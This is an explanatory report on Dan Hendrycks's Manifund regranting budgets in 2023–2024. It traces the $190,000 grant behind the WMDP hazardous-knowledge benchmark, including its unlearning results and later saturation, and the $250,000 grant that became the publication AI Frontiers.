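# Dan Hendrycks's regranting budget on Manifund, 2023–2024

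## Where the 2023 budget came from and how large it was

An anonymous donor supplied the money that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gave away in 2023 through the funding website Manifund. Hendrycks could direct up to about $400,000 that year, but Manifund's accounts of 2023 don't list his allotment separately. His two large recorded grants are $190,000 for the dataset behind WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in AI models, and $250,000 from his 2024 budget for AI Safety & Society, the publication that became AI Frontiers.

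Hendrycks is executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. Manifund is a US charity whose website lets donors fund projects in public view. It began as the charitable arm of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Its two staff members in 2023 were Manifold co-founder Austin Chen, who spent about half his time on Manifund, and Rachel Weinberg, who built the website. In its review of the year, Manifund reported that $2.06 million went to 88 projects, including about $1.57 million for technical AI safety.

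### How regranting works

Most of this money came through regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to a chosen individual, the regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, pioneered the model and distributed about $100 million in six months. Manifund opened its regranting programme in July 2023 with about $2 million.

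In its launch announcement, Manifund described five steps in making a grant. A donor gives money to Manifund. The donor then divides it among regrantors, and can later raise the budget of one who is doing well. Each regrantor picks projects and writes an explanation for every grant. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in keeping with the charity's mission, and if they approve it, they credit the money to the recipient's account on the site. The recipient withdraws it and starts work. Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks once a regrantor and a recipient had talked.

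A regrantor's explanation for a grant is public, along with the amount and the names of both parties. Hendrycks's comment on *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, Manifund's listing for the WMDP dataset, is an example of the format, in which a regrantor gives the main points in favour of the grant, then any reservations, how they chose the amount, and any conflicts of interest.

Hendrycks could recommend grants, but like all Manifund regrantors he never held the money, and Manifund made the final decision. Under its rules, Manifund can veto any grant for any reason, though it promises to defer strongly to regrantors' judgement and to look more closely when they fund their own projects. The distinction between a budget and money in hand became important in December 2023, when the recommendations added up to more than Manifund had left to pay.

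Manifund argued that regranting was fast and drew on regrantors' local knowledge. FTX's collapse had left many applicants waiting a long time for answers, and one person can decide faster than a committee. A researcher with a budget also knows people whom a foundation would have to investigate from scratch. Two of the grants Manifund praised in its review went to people the regrantor had once mentored. The drawback is that regrantors who fund people they know will often fund people they work with. Relying on personal contacts also narrows the range of projects they find. A commenter on the launch post argued that regrantors with similar networks would find similar projects, and Manifund's founders agreed that their first group drew heavily from the San Francisco Bay Area.

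### Donor D and the five large regrantors

The programme began after Manifund was introduced in May 2023 to a donor it has called only "D". D liked the Future Fund's arrangement and wanted to fund their own set of regrantors, with about $1.5 million to spend over the year. Manifund already had most of what this required, because it had built a website, a charity and a payment process for an earlier prize round on forecasting projects. Chen and Weinberg also had spare time while they waited for that round to finish.

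Donor D, the anonymous donor, nominated Hendrycks as a regrantor. When a reader objected under the launch post that Manifund's founders seemed to have chosen themselves as regrantors, Chen replied that the donor had nominated "the $400k regrantors" and that Manifund's team had chosen the ones with $50,000. Manifund, the charity that would later have to judge Hendrycks's recommendations, had therefore not selected him.

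Manifund's review names four of the five large regrantors in its account of the group:

- Hendrycks.
- Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic.
- Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI.

The fifth was almost certainly Tristan Hume, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, though this is an inference. Hume directed $150,000 to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, which is three times a small regrantor's budget. An older version of Manifund's list of regrantors also places Hume with the other four at the top, above everyone with a small budget.

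Manifund thought five regrantors were too few, and wanted more discussion among them and a wider range of grants. It added a second group with budgets of about $50,000 each, which it funded itself, mostly from a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder associated with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Many of these small regrantors had little or no record of giving money away, and Manifund regarded them as bets. Chen and Weinberg took $50,000 each, which was the decision that had drawn the objection. They argued that they couldn't build a good tool for regrantors without using it, and Chen said they had told their main donor in advance.

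One reader asked whether FTX money paid for any of these budgets. FTX's Future Fund had given the charity half a million dollars in 2022 for a different programme, which let Manifold's users turn play money into donations. Chen answered that Manifund intended to pay for regrants out of its other two large donations. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, an unsuccessful request to the foundation Open Philanthropy in late summer 2023, gives the three donations as about $1.5 million from the anonymous Donor D, $0.5 million from the Future Fund and $0.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The FTX money was set aside and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donation went mainly to the small regrantors, so Hendrycks's budget came from Donor D.

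### How much money there was

The launch post announced 14 regrantors with budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each, but did not list each regrantor's budget. Chen's reply about "the $400k regrantors" provided some of this information. The year-end review described the budgets more carefully, giving the five "max budgets" of about $400,000 each and a total pool of $1.4 million.

The $1.4 million pool was too small for all five regrantors to reach their $400,000 limits, which would have taken $2.0 million. Aschenbrenner reached his on a single project, giving $200,000 for computing costs in alignment research that Ethan Perez of Anthropic was mentoring and another $200,000 two months later. That left about $1.0 million for the other four, whose limits added up to $1.6 million.

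Manifund's figures for the two groups show that it had stretched the smaller budgets in the same way. The budget totals in the third row are calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Large regrantors | Small regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 11 |
| Budget per person | up to about $400,000 | about $50,000 |
| Sum of the budgets | about $2.0 million | about $550,000 |
| Money in the pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
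| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |

Manifund expected some of the small regrantors to be inactive or to withdraw, and it set their budgets with that in mind. It didn't explain the large regrantors' budgets this way, but the numbers would make sense if it had also promised each of them more than an equal share, assuming that not everyone would use it.

Hendrycks could have directed at most $400,000 under the original terms, but that ceiling should not be reported as money he had. An equal split of the pool would have given each of the five regrantors $280,000. The first request for the WMDP dataset was for the same amount, but this is not evidence of a private allotment, because Hendrycks explained the request as the researchers' own estimate of what the dataset would cost. The ceilings were also not fixed, and Manifund raised Hubinger's during the year to encourage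 more grants.

The five large regrantors probably had between $1.4 million and $1.5 million in total. Donor D wanted to spend $1.5 million, but Manifund later put the pool at $1.4 million without explaining the difference. The year's totals fit the higher number slightly better. Manifund reported $2.012 million in grants, of which $95,000 came from donors other than regrantors, leaving about $1.92 million. Donor D's $1.5 million and the $400,000 for small regrantors add up to $1.9 million, although the comparison is approximate because regrantors also received a few donations from the public. Hendrycks's $190,000 for WMDP would be about an eighth of the large regrantors' pool, or slightly more.

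### A slow year and a crowded December

At the launch, Chen was already worried because regrantors had held their budgets for a few weeks and were using them less than he had hoped. A week later, Manifund counted about $70,000 committed across six large grants. Chen guessed that grants were slow because regrantors are busy, write-ups take time, and funders were playing "funder chicken", each waiting for someone else to pay first. He organised an online evening for regrantors to write. The regrantors were unpaid, whereas the Future Fund had paid its regrantors.

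Donor D reviewed the results in September, judged the grants somewhat better than expected, and was open to renewing the programme for 2024. But according to Manifund, the large regrantors tended to make fewer grants than the small ones and to take less part in discussion with other regrantors. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants to technical safety projects. Until the last couple of weeks of the year, Manifund expected much of the large regrantors' pool to go unspent.

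Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave then sent in a run of late recommendations that totalled more than the pool could cover. Manifund refused two that it would have approved at another time, and apologised to the people who had been led to expect the money. It has not named the two projects or the regrantors who recommended them. Any of the three could have done so, and nothing in the record ties either project to Hendrycks. Manifund approved the WMDP grant that Hendrycks recommended but cut it from $280,000 to $190,000, which was the last of the money for regrantors.

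Manifund blamed the slow year on Donor D's choice of people whose strong credentials and good judgement put them in demand elsewhere. It thought a budget of $400,000 was too small to justify much of their time. This is plausible for Hendrycks, who was running an organisation and would have had to take time from that work to search for unknown projects. It fits Hubinger less well, since he made nine grants while holding a full-time research job, with a budget ceiling that started at about the same level. Willingness to search seems to have varied a good deal among five equally busy people.

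The rush itself had a simpler cause, the deadline. Manifund had announced that the round would end when the pool ran out or after six months, which meant around the turn of the year. A regrantor who expects to lose an unspent budget has good reason to spend it before the deadline, but little to lose by waiting until then for a better project. Manifund thought it unlikely that the best opportunities had all appeared in late December. More probably, it wrote, the regrantors could have found slightly better projects earlier in the year or funded the same ones sooner. It concluded that future budgets should not reward people for waiting until a week before they expire.

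That criticism is aimed at the group and may fit Hendrycks less well than the others. In his write-up for WMDP, he cited an executive order on AI as a reason the research was timely. President Biden signed that order only at the end of October, so it could not have prompted a grant in the summer. Even so, waiting hurt the project, because the size of the grant then depended on what other regrantors had left in the pool.

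Manifund kept the method but changed the size of the budgets. *Regranting in 2026*, a Manifund fundraising appeal, sets out a basic plan for 10 to 15 regrantors, who would each start with $100,000 and receive more if their grants look good. This gives regrantors a reason to begin early, since they must make grants before they can earn a larger budget.

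## The WMDP grant at the end of 2023 and what it produced

The first of Hendrycks's two large grants went to Alexander Pan and Nat Li, students at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted to make AI models forget knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Pan was a PhD student with two first-author papers at leading machine learning conferences, and Li was a third-year undergraduate who had co-authored two papers. In their Manifund application, *Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs*, they proposed creating a set of test questions on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then developing unlearning techniques, which change a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge but keeps its general abilities. They would then take the results to NIST, the US standards agency.

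The grant was to pay consultants and contractors to write the questions. These had to cover precursors, the application's term for knowledge that is harmless in itself but required for more dangerous work. The main risk, according to the application, was that the consultants would be hard to direct. If they wrote questions about general biology and chemistry, the dataset would be useless for unlearning, because a model that forgot the material would only lose general scientific knowledge.

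Hendrycks, who disclosed that he would advise the project, argued in his public comment that removing hazardous capabilities would greatly reduce the existential risk from malicious use of AI. He vouched for Pan's record. He also thought the timing was right because Biden's executive order had directed NIST to help develop standards for "dual-use foundation models", which gave research a better chance of shaping regulation. He cautioned that the project was complex and had to be done well on a short timeline.

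Rachel Weinberg approved the project for Manifund as clearly within its scope, though the depleted pool could cover only $190,000 of the $280,000 requested.

Manifund's fundraising appeal for 2026 dates the grant to January 2024. The project page has no calendar date, and in November 2026 the comments by Hendrycks and Weinberg were labeled only "almost 3 years ago", which fits both late December 2023 and January 2024. Hendrycks probably recommended the grant in December, and Manifund may have recorded or paid it in the new year.

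### Who paid for the rest

The benchmark cost somewhat more than the grant. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) put the cost of developing it at over $200,000 in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Time reported in March 2024 that CAIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, had together paid the experts $200,000. Neither account mentions Manifund. In their acknowledgements, Li and colleagues thanked funders who had supported three of the authors individually, but not Manifund or its donor.

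The $190,000 most likely made up the bulk of what CAIS and Scale AI paid out, with the two organisations adding the remaining $10,000 or more. If Manifund's money had come on top of their $200,000, the experts would have cost about $390,000, far more than the $280,000 the researchers had estimated for the whole dataset. This is an inference, since no published breakdown shows who paid what. The total probably leaves out much work by salaried staff, as the paper has more than 50 authors from 23 institutions.

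### Writing and filtering the questions

CAIS and Scale AI assembled a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's launch announcement. The experts began with threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would have to take and where an AI model might help. For cyberattacks, the steps ran from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. The question writers concentrated on the stage of finding vulnerabilities and building tools to exploit them, which is often the hardest. The biology questions covered the steps from planning an attack to building and testing an agent, and the chemistry questions went from obtaining materials to using a finished weapon.

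Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science that a model should keep, dangerous information that nobody should publish, and an intermediate category closely related to the dangerous information. They wrote questions only about the intermediate category, expecting that a model that lost this knowledge would also lose the most dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

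The team then removed anything an expert considered sensitive. Two more specialists reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers assessed the dataset against US export controls. The researchers removed 122 biosecurity questions in the review and kept them as a private test.

The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions. The revised version has 3,668, of which 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. All are multiple-choice with four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

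### Unlearning results in 2024

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method with the benchmark. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It retrains the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss uses texts on hazardous subjects. It measures the squared distance between the model's activations at one layer and a fixed random vector scaled up by a constant. Minimising it drives the activations towards large, meaningless values that later layers process poorly. The retain loss uses ordinary text from Wikipedia and measures how far the activations have moved from those of the original model. The number α sets how strongly the training protects general knowledge. An earlier version, CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to resemble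 a novice's understanding. Further experiments showed that the effect came from the size of the activations, regardless of their direction, so the researchers switched to a random direction.

They tested RMU on three open models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, is the measure of general knowledge.

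| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These were strong results for 2024. Three older methods, tried on Zephyr-7B, either left much of the hazardous knowledge in place or did far more damage to general ability. But although the MMLU average dropped only slightly, scores fell sharply in some closely related subjects. Yi-34B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, below chance, and its score on computer security fell from 84% to 46%. Its college biology score dropped by only about five points. The application had identified the loss of ordinary science as a risk, though Li and colleagues traced the problem to the Wikipedia text in the retain loss, which didn't help RMU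 distinguish hazardous virology from introductory virology.

The 122 private questions were a check on whether the consultants had written about the right things. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones, although it comes from one small model and from questions the same project produced.

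Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemical knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to a model's general abilities.

### Use and saturation in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have continued to report WMDP scores. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Amazon used the biology and chemistry questions to assess that model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) names the benchmark in describing how the company manages risk, although this adoption is less independent than Amazon's because the 2024 paper lists xAI among its authors' affiliations. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open models on WMDP, and even the weakest answered 78.1% of the biology questions correctly. The UK government's AI researchers also include the test in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations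 they host, whose *WMDP* page records an update in February 2026.

Scores have risen much higher since the first release. The last column below comes from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), and the expert figures are the baselines that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used for its risk thresholds. Testing conditions differed, so small gaps between columns mean little.

| Field | Human experts | GPT-4, 2024 | Nova Premier, 2025 | Grok 4.6, 2026 |
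|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60.5% | 82.2% | 84% | 90.0% |
| Chemistry | 43.3% | 64.7% | 66% | 85.3% |
| Cybersecurity | no figure | 55.3% | no figure | 90.1% |

GPT-4 already scored well above the expert baselines in biology and chemistry when the benchmark came out, so those parts had limited room to measure further progress by the best models. The cybersecurity questions stayed useful for longer, but scores on them are now close to the ceiling too. Grok 4.6 scored slightly lower than its predecessor, Grok 4.5, in biology and chemistry, which is more likely noise near the top of the scale than a loss of knowledge. The two-point gap in chemistry is about eight questions.

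Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had already judged WMDP largely saturated. In their review of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI, they found it among the three most common public tests of biological risk. They considered it much less informative than the Virology Capabilities Test, a newer benchmark co-authored by Hendrycks on troubleshooting laboratory work, and thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. This is a milder version of the failure that Pan and Li had feared, but Ho and Berg suggested that it arose because the project had designed the questions more to support unlearning than to measure practical laboratory skill.

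Cybersecurity evaluators are also moving to tests of what models can do. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular released a benchmark in June 2026 that requires models to carry out attacks, for example by reaching a restricted network.

### What a score can and cannot show

A low WMDP score was always more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model without the relevant knowledge would probably be of little help to an attacker, but that a model with it might still be unable to combine it into a working plan. Time made the same point in 2024, citing research in which GPT-4 gave would-be attackers no more help than the internet did, despite its 82% in biology. Leading models now all score highly, so it is hard to tell from their scores which is more dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026),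 which uses the chemistry questions, cautions that they don't test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could apply its knowledge to a multi-step task.

High scores overstate what a model knows, because many of the multiple-choice questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and dropped every item that the models could still guess. This removed 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, almost a third.

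The same finding slightly changes how to interpret the 2024 unlearning results. A model that had only lost facts about biology could still reach 46% by picking long answers, yet the models scored between 31% and 34% after RMU. The method seems to have disrupted how they handled the whole subject, which would also explain the losses in introductory virology. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it.

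The evidence suggests that unlearning does not reliably keep knowledge out of a model. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep control of their models, and acknowledged that it would not protect a model whose weights, the numbers that define it, are public. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Time that a low score might not show whether information had been removed from a model. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed later research and concluded that existing unlearning methods are vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and hard to evaluate.

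O'Brien and colleagues doubted unlearning, the technique WMDP was meant to promote, and preferred to filter hazardous text out of the training data so that a model never learns it. Their filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards, though they could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. The researchers drew their filter keywords from the texts that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning, and they measured success with the WMDP biology questions.

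Those companion texts also have problems. The unlearning paper *SHRED* (2026) searched them for the longer keywords in each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes many of the cybersecurity texts as copies of web pages with up to three useful sentences among menus and buttons. An unlearning method can therefore remove everything in the texts from a model and still leave it able to answer many of the questions. The grant probably had little to do with these problems, since it was meant to pay experts for questions and the researchers gathered the cybersecurity texts by automated search.

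### Was it one of Manifund's best grants?

Manifund lists WMDP fourth among the "top hits" in its appeal for 2026 and calls it the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in unlearning research. In a follow-up post, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, it credits Hendrycks with regrants that "led to the WMDP benchmark". Both posts are part of a campaign to raise at least $2 million for more regranting, and Manifund argues in the appeal that a few successes can prove the programme's value. Manifund compiled the list itself rather than through an outside review, starting from a ranking by Anthropic's AI agent Claude Cowork and taking the top five grants and the eighth.

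The claim about unlearning research still holds up. O'Brien and colleagues, who had no stake in the appeal, describe the biology questions as widely used for testing safeguards, and researchers were still building on WMDP in 2026. That is a good return on $190,000 in research use. It is harder to show that the benchmark made anyone safer. Pan and Li had hoped to inform NIST's standards, and the published paper still described influence on NIST as a hope.

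Manifund's credit also depends on what would have happened without its money. The paper appeared in early March 2024, about two months after the grant, with thousands of expert-checked questions and a full set of experiments, which suggests that much of the work was already under way. CAIS and Scale AI were both involved and could plausibly have found another $190,000, and the project went ahead even after its requested budget was cut by about a third. But the grant was nearly as large as the reported payments to experts. The application also ends with "None", probably in answer to Manifund's usual question about other funding. If so, the students had no other money lined up when they applied.

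Manifund's appeal contains better evidence for some of its other successes. For example, it quotes the AI consciousness researcher Rob Long calling a $7,200 grant "absolutely clutch" for the work that led to his organisation, but it has no comparable statement from Pan or Li. Some version of WMDP would probably have appeared without the grant, perhaps later or with fewer questions, and part of the $190,000 may have replaced money that CAIS and Scale AI would otherwise have spent.

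## The 2024 budget and the grant that became AI Frontiers

Hendrycks's other large grant was $250,000 for a new publication on AI safety. It came from his 2024 budget, which is harder to trace than his 2023 budget. Manifund doesn't appear to have disclosed who funded the 2024 round or how much of it Hendrycks could direct.

The source of Hendrycks's 2024 budget is unknown. An obvious candidate is Donor D, who was open to renewing the programme after reviewing its results in September 2023. Some of the same regrantors also took part again. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Jesse Richardson's spring 2025 review of past grants for Manifund, discusses large grants by Hendrycks and two of the other four large regrantors of 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had used up his 2023 budget, gave the research group Epoch AI $200,000 to pilot a benchmark, and Adam Gleave gave $100,000 in February 2025 to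 SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. But a different donor could have chosen the same people. On its regranting page in March 2025, Manifund named no donor and offered to let anyone giving about $50,000 or more nominate regrantors.

### How large the 2024 round was

Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public dashboard of its grants, showed in mid-2026 that regrantors had given away $5.1 million since the programme began. Subtracting the roughly $1.9 million for 2023 and the $2.0 million for the 2025 round, which ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026, gives a rough estimate of about $1.2 million for 2024.

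This estimate could be off by about $200,000, partly because a grant made around New Year, such as the one for WMDP, might count towards either round. It also covers only money given away. The budget could have been larger, though probably not by much, since Manifund put its entire regranting budget up to 2026 at $5.2 million.

On this estimate, the 2024 round was the smallest of the three, and Hendrycks's grant took about a fifth of it. His, Aschenbrenner's and Gleave's grants together came to nearly half. In an early 2024 funding application, *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, Manifund had set a goal of moving between $10 million and $100 million that year across all its programmes, up from about $3.3 million over the year before.

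Hendrycks must have had at least $250,000 to direct, assuming the whole grant came from one year's budget. He probably carried nothing over, because the WMDP grant had used the last of the 2023 pool. Richardson said that regranting budgets in general ran from $50,000 to $400,000, the same range as in 2023, so Hendrycks's limit may again have been $400,000, which would have left him up to $150,000 for other projects.

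The more exact figures that have been published probably belong to a different year. Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* (2026) gives a total of $1.4 million for the 2024 round, alongside an automated check that found 13 budgets of $100,000 to $350,000. Manifund had 13 regrantors in 2025, which suggests that the list of budgets is from that year. The check also gives the sum of the budgets as $1.575 million, when they add up to $1.75 million. None of these numbers is good evidence of what Hendrycks received. He was also not among the first ten regrantors that Manifund announced for 2025.

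### The application for AI Safety & Society

AI Frontiers applied to Manifund under the name AI Safety & Society (AISS). Its application, *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, proposed a website where prominent thinkers would write about AI safety for a wide audience. It would fill a gap between social media, which is fast and informal, and academic publishing, which is rigorous but slow. The model was Lawfare, a US website on law and national security where specialists write about current events.

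AISS planned to publish on a predictable schedule. It would commission articles from academics, business leaders and think tank fellows whom CAIS already knew, and keep some writers and editors on staff so it would not depend entirely on outsiders. The applicants promised to vet writers for relevance and coherence but not otherwise restrict their ideas.

Most of the money was for salaries. An editor would hold articles to a standard, remove jargon and decide when each piece came out. A project manager would find outside writers and oversee the project, while in-house writers would produce articles regularly. The rest would go on marketing. The application has no breakdown of the $250,000 among these uses, and Hendrycks explained the amount only by writing that he had reviewed a budget.

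The application listed three people, all from CAIS:

- Hendrycks himself.
- Oliver Zhang, the managing director, who had co-founded the training programme MATS.
- Richard Crook, the communications director, who had spent more than a decade at the BBC as a journalist, editor and adviser to its chairman.

Hendrycks was therefore judging a proposal from a team that included him, though his conflict-of-interest note mentioned only that he would advise the project. He supported the grant because he thought there was a need for such a platform and that its plan for having an effect was strong. He also cited the team's experience in journalism and editing, CAIS's good contacts among researchers, and the interest several outside contributors had already shown.

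The second reason depended mainly on Crook, since the application described Hendrycks's record in terms of research citations and Zhang's in terms of MATS. The first reason is also open to question. The applicants called the niche "currently nonexistent", but in their list of risks they conceded that people could already find AI news and analysis in many places, and that AISS would need something to set it apart. CAIS already had its own newsletter for non-technical readers.

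Hendrycks's two reservations were that it might be hard to sustain a high rate of good contributions and that the publication might need a lot of marketing to find readers. The applicants had already raised both. They had warned that the field was small, that they would need many writers who were both expert and engaging, and that they would have to keep this up "daily and weekly". They had also expected difficulty in building an audience for a new website outside any existing blogging platform. Hendrycks was one of the applicants, which may explain why his public review added little to the application.

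Richardson confirms the amount of $250,000. Hendrycks probably made the grant in December 2024, a year after his recommendation for WMDP, but the project page dates his comment only as "almost 2 years ago", which in late 2026 could mean any time from about November 2024 to February 2025.

### The launch of AI Frontiers

AISS never launched under that name. About two weeks after AI Frontiers launched, Richardson identified AISS as its proposed name and Hendrycks as its editor-in-chief. This account, which comes from the funder, is the clearest record of the link. In a 2026 post about possible regrantors, Manifund also credits Hendrycks with the grant that led to "the AI Frontiers substack". Substack is a newsletter publishing service, and AI Frontiers also has its own website.

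Corin Katzke wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #51* that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had introduced AI Frontiers the week before. The newsletter's archive (2025) dates that issue to 15 April, so AI Frontiers launched in the second week of April 2025, about four months after the grant. That is quick for a publication that still had to find writers, and it suggests CAIS had done some of the preparation before the money arrived.

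Katzke described six opening articles:

| Subject | Authors |
|---|---|
| Why a race to superintelligence would harm US national security | Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, researchers |
| Designing AI policy for opportunity as well as risk | Kevin Frazier, a fellow in law at Texas |
| What AI can learn from risk management in other industries | Malcolm Murray, a researcher and forecaster |
| The difficulty of governing AI agents | Noam Kolt, a professor at the Hebrew University |
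| Whether developers can stop people manipulating AI models | Andy Zou, co-founder of the security company Gray Swan AI, and Jason Hausenloy, staff writer |
| Why the US should not sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China | Jason Hausenloy, staff writer |

This was close to the mixture AISS had proposed. Three articles came entirely from outside contributors, and Hausenloy or Katzke, who also wrote for CAIS's newsletter, wrote or co-wrote the other three. The articles also took different positions. Katzke and Futerman argued that the US and China had a shared interest in avoiding a race, while Hausenloy was concerned with keeping the American lead in deploying AI. Frazier complained that too few people could get the computing power to build useful systems, which is far from the usual concerns of AI safety.

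Richardson was impressed by the quality and scope of the first two weeks' articles and trusted the CAIS team to do the work well. But he described his views in the review as low-confidence, and two weeks is too short to test whether a publication can keep going.

### Who runs it and what it covers

CAIS still supports AI Frontiers, according to the publication's *About* page from mid-2026. Two of the three people from the application run it, Hendrycks as editor-in-chief and Zhang as executive editor. Adam Khoja is head of publications, Simon Goldstein and Wesley Holliday are senior editors, Arunim Agarwal is associate editor, and Laura Hiscott is a core contributor. Crook, whose BBC career had been the team's main journalistic credential, is not listed.

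The staffing has moved away from the original plan. AISS wanted in-house writers, but Hiscott is the only one of the seven people on the 2026 list whose title suggests regular writing. Five of the seven are editors of some kind, and nobody has a marketing title. AI Frontiers now seems to rely more on outside authors. It takes submissions from experts in any discipline and chooses them for important ideas and accessible writing.

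Its subject has grown broader too. AISS was to be a platform for discussing AI safety, whereas AI Frontiers describes itself as a place for expert debate on the impacts of AI. Its *Publish an Article* lists jobs and the economy as topics, alongside policy, technology and security. The broader subject makes it easier to find writers, one of the two problems Hendrycks had foreseen. It may also attract readers who would not have opened a publication with "AI Safety" in its name. However, some articles will be only loosely connected to the reason for the grant.

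### Supply of articles and readership

AI Frontiers was still publishing 14 months after its launch. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Frontiers* podcast, which narrates the articles, carried a piece by Afek Shamir on what a US order issued on 12 June meant for Europe. The order required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Publishing an article on such an event within the same month is what AISS had meant by timely, and is far faster than an academic journal could manage.

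So AI Frontiers has not closed for lack of good articles, which was Hendrycks's first reservation. Whether it met the application's more demanding aim of a predictable schedule is harder to judge, because it doesn't publish figures for its output. A publication can survive for a year on one article a month, but that would fall short of the daily and weekly work described in the plan.

There is even less evidence on his second reservation, about finding readers. AI Frontiers gives no subscriber or traffic numbers on its *About* page, and Manifund cites none when it credits Hendrycks with the grant. By contrast, Richardson reported that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that other regrantors supported with $37,000, had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers since its first regrant. AI Frontiers shouldn't be expected to match that growth, because ChinaTalk already had an established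 audience. But since the AI Frontiers grant was partly for marketing, readership figures would be the most direct test of its success.

Manifund included ChinaTalk in its 2026 list of "top hits" and left out AI Frontiers. The omission is weak evidence of failure, since the list had only six places for about 200 projects, but it means Manifund has made no detailed public case for the results of one of its largest grants. Hendrycks's $250,000 grant was larger than the biggest regrant in the 2025 round, which was $200,000. Two regrantors in that round spent $70,000 to fund a whole fellowship for people blogging about AI.

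It is also unclear how much the grant changed. The application, like the one for WMDP, apparently reported no other funding, but AISS was a project of an established organisation with staff, contacts and a newsletter to announce it in. Commenting in Richardson's review, Austin Chen grouped the grant with two others to organisations that already had plenty of money. He compared such grants to topping up a company that had raised serious investment, when regranting was meant to find people other funders had overlooked.

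Based on a rough guess at salaries, the $250,000 would probably have paid two or three people in San Francisco for about a year, with little left for marketing. AI Frontiers has lasted longer than that, so CAIS or another funder has presumably covered much of the later cost. If CAIS could pay for the second year, it might have found the money for the first, although a full budget at the start could have let AI Frontiers hire sooner and launch with more articles.

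## The full list of grants and how Manifund treated their links to CAIS

The two known grants from Hendrycks's budgets total $440,000, and both went to projects he was involved in. Manifund allowed regrantors to fund such projects and promised to check them more closely, but it said very little publicly about how it checked these two.

| Date | Project | Recipient | Amount | Tie to CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
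| December 2023 or January 2024 | Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs, which became WMDP | Alexander Pan and Nat Li, UC Berkeley | $190,000 | Hendrycks advised it, and CAIS developed the benchmark with Scale AI |
| Probably December 2024 | AI Safety & Society (AISS), which became AI Frontiers | CAIS | $250,000 | CAIS ran it, and Hendrycks was on the team and later editor-in-chief |

All of this money went to CAIS-linked projects, if that means projects that CAIS runs or staffs, or that Hendrycks advises. Counting only money given to CAIS itself would leave out the WMDP grant and lower the share to 57%.

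The broader definition is more realistic. When CAIS raised money on Manifund in 2024, it listed the WMDP paper as an example of its own research and noted that Hendrycks was the last author, usually the senior researcher's position. Hendrycks also seems to have written part of the WMDP application on Manifund. Its team section describes Pan and Li in the third person, then adds "I will also help advise this project" and mentions a long record of empirical research on AI safety, which fits Hendrycks but neither student. He therefore probably did more than choose an application that two students had sent in. This was not irregular, since Manifund encouraged regrantors to start projects themselves.

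### Could there be other grants?

This list may be incomplete. Manifund counted 331 regrants on its dashboard in mid-2026. Hendrycks made none of the 146 from the 2025 round, but the other 185, from the 2023 and 2024 rounds, could include smaller grants of his that are not listed here.

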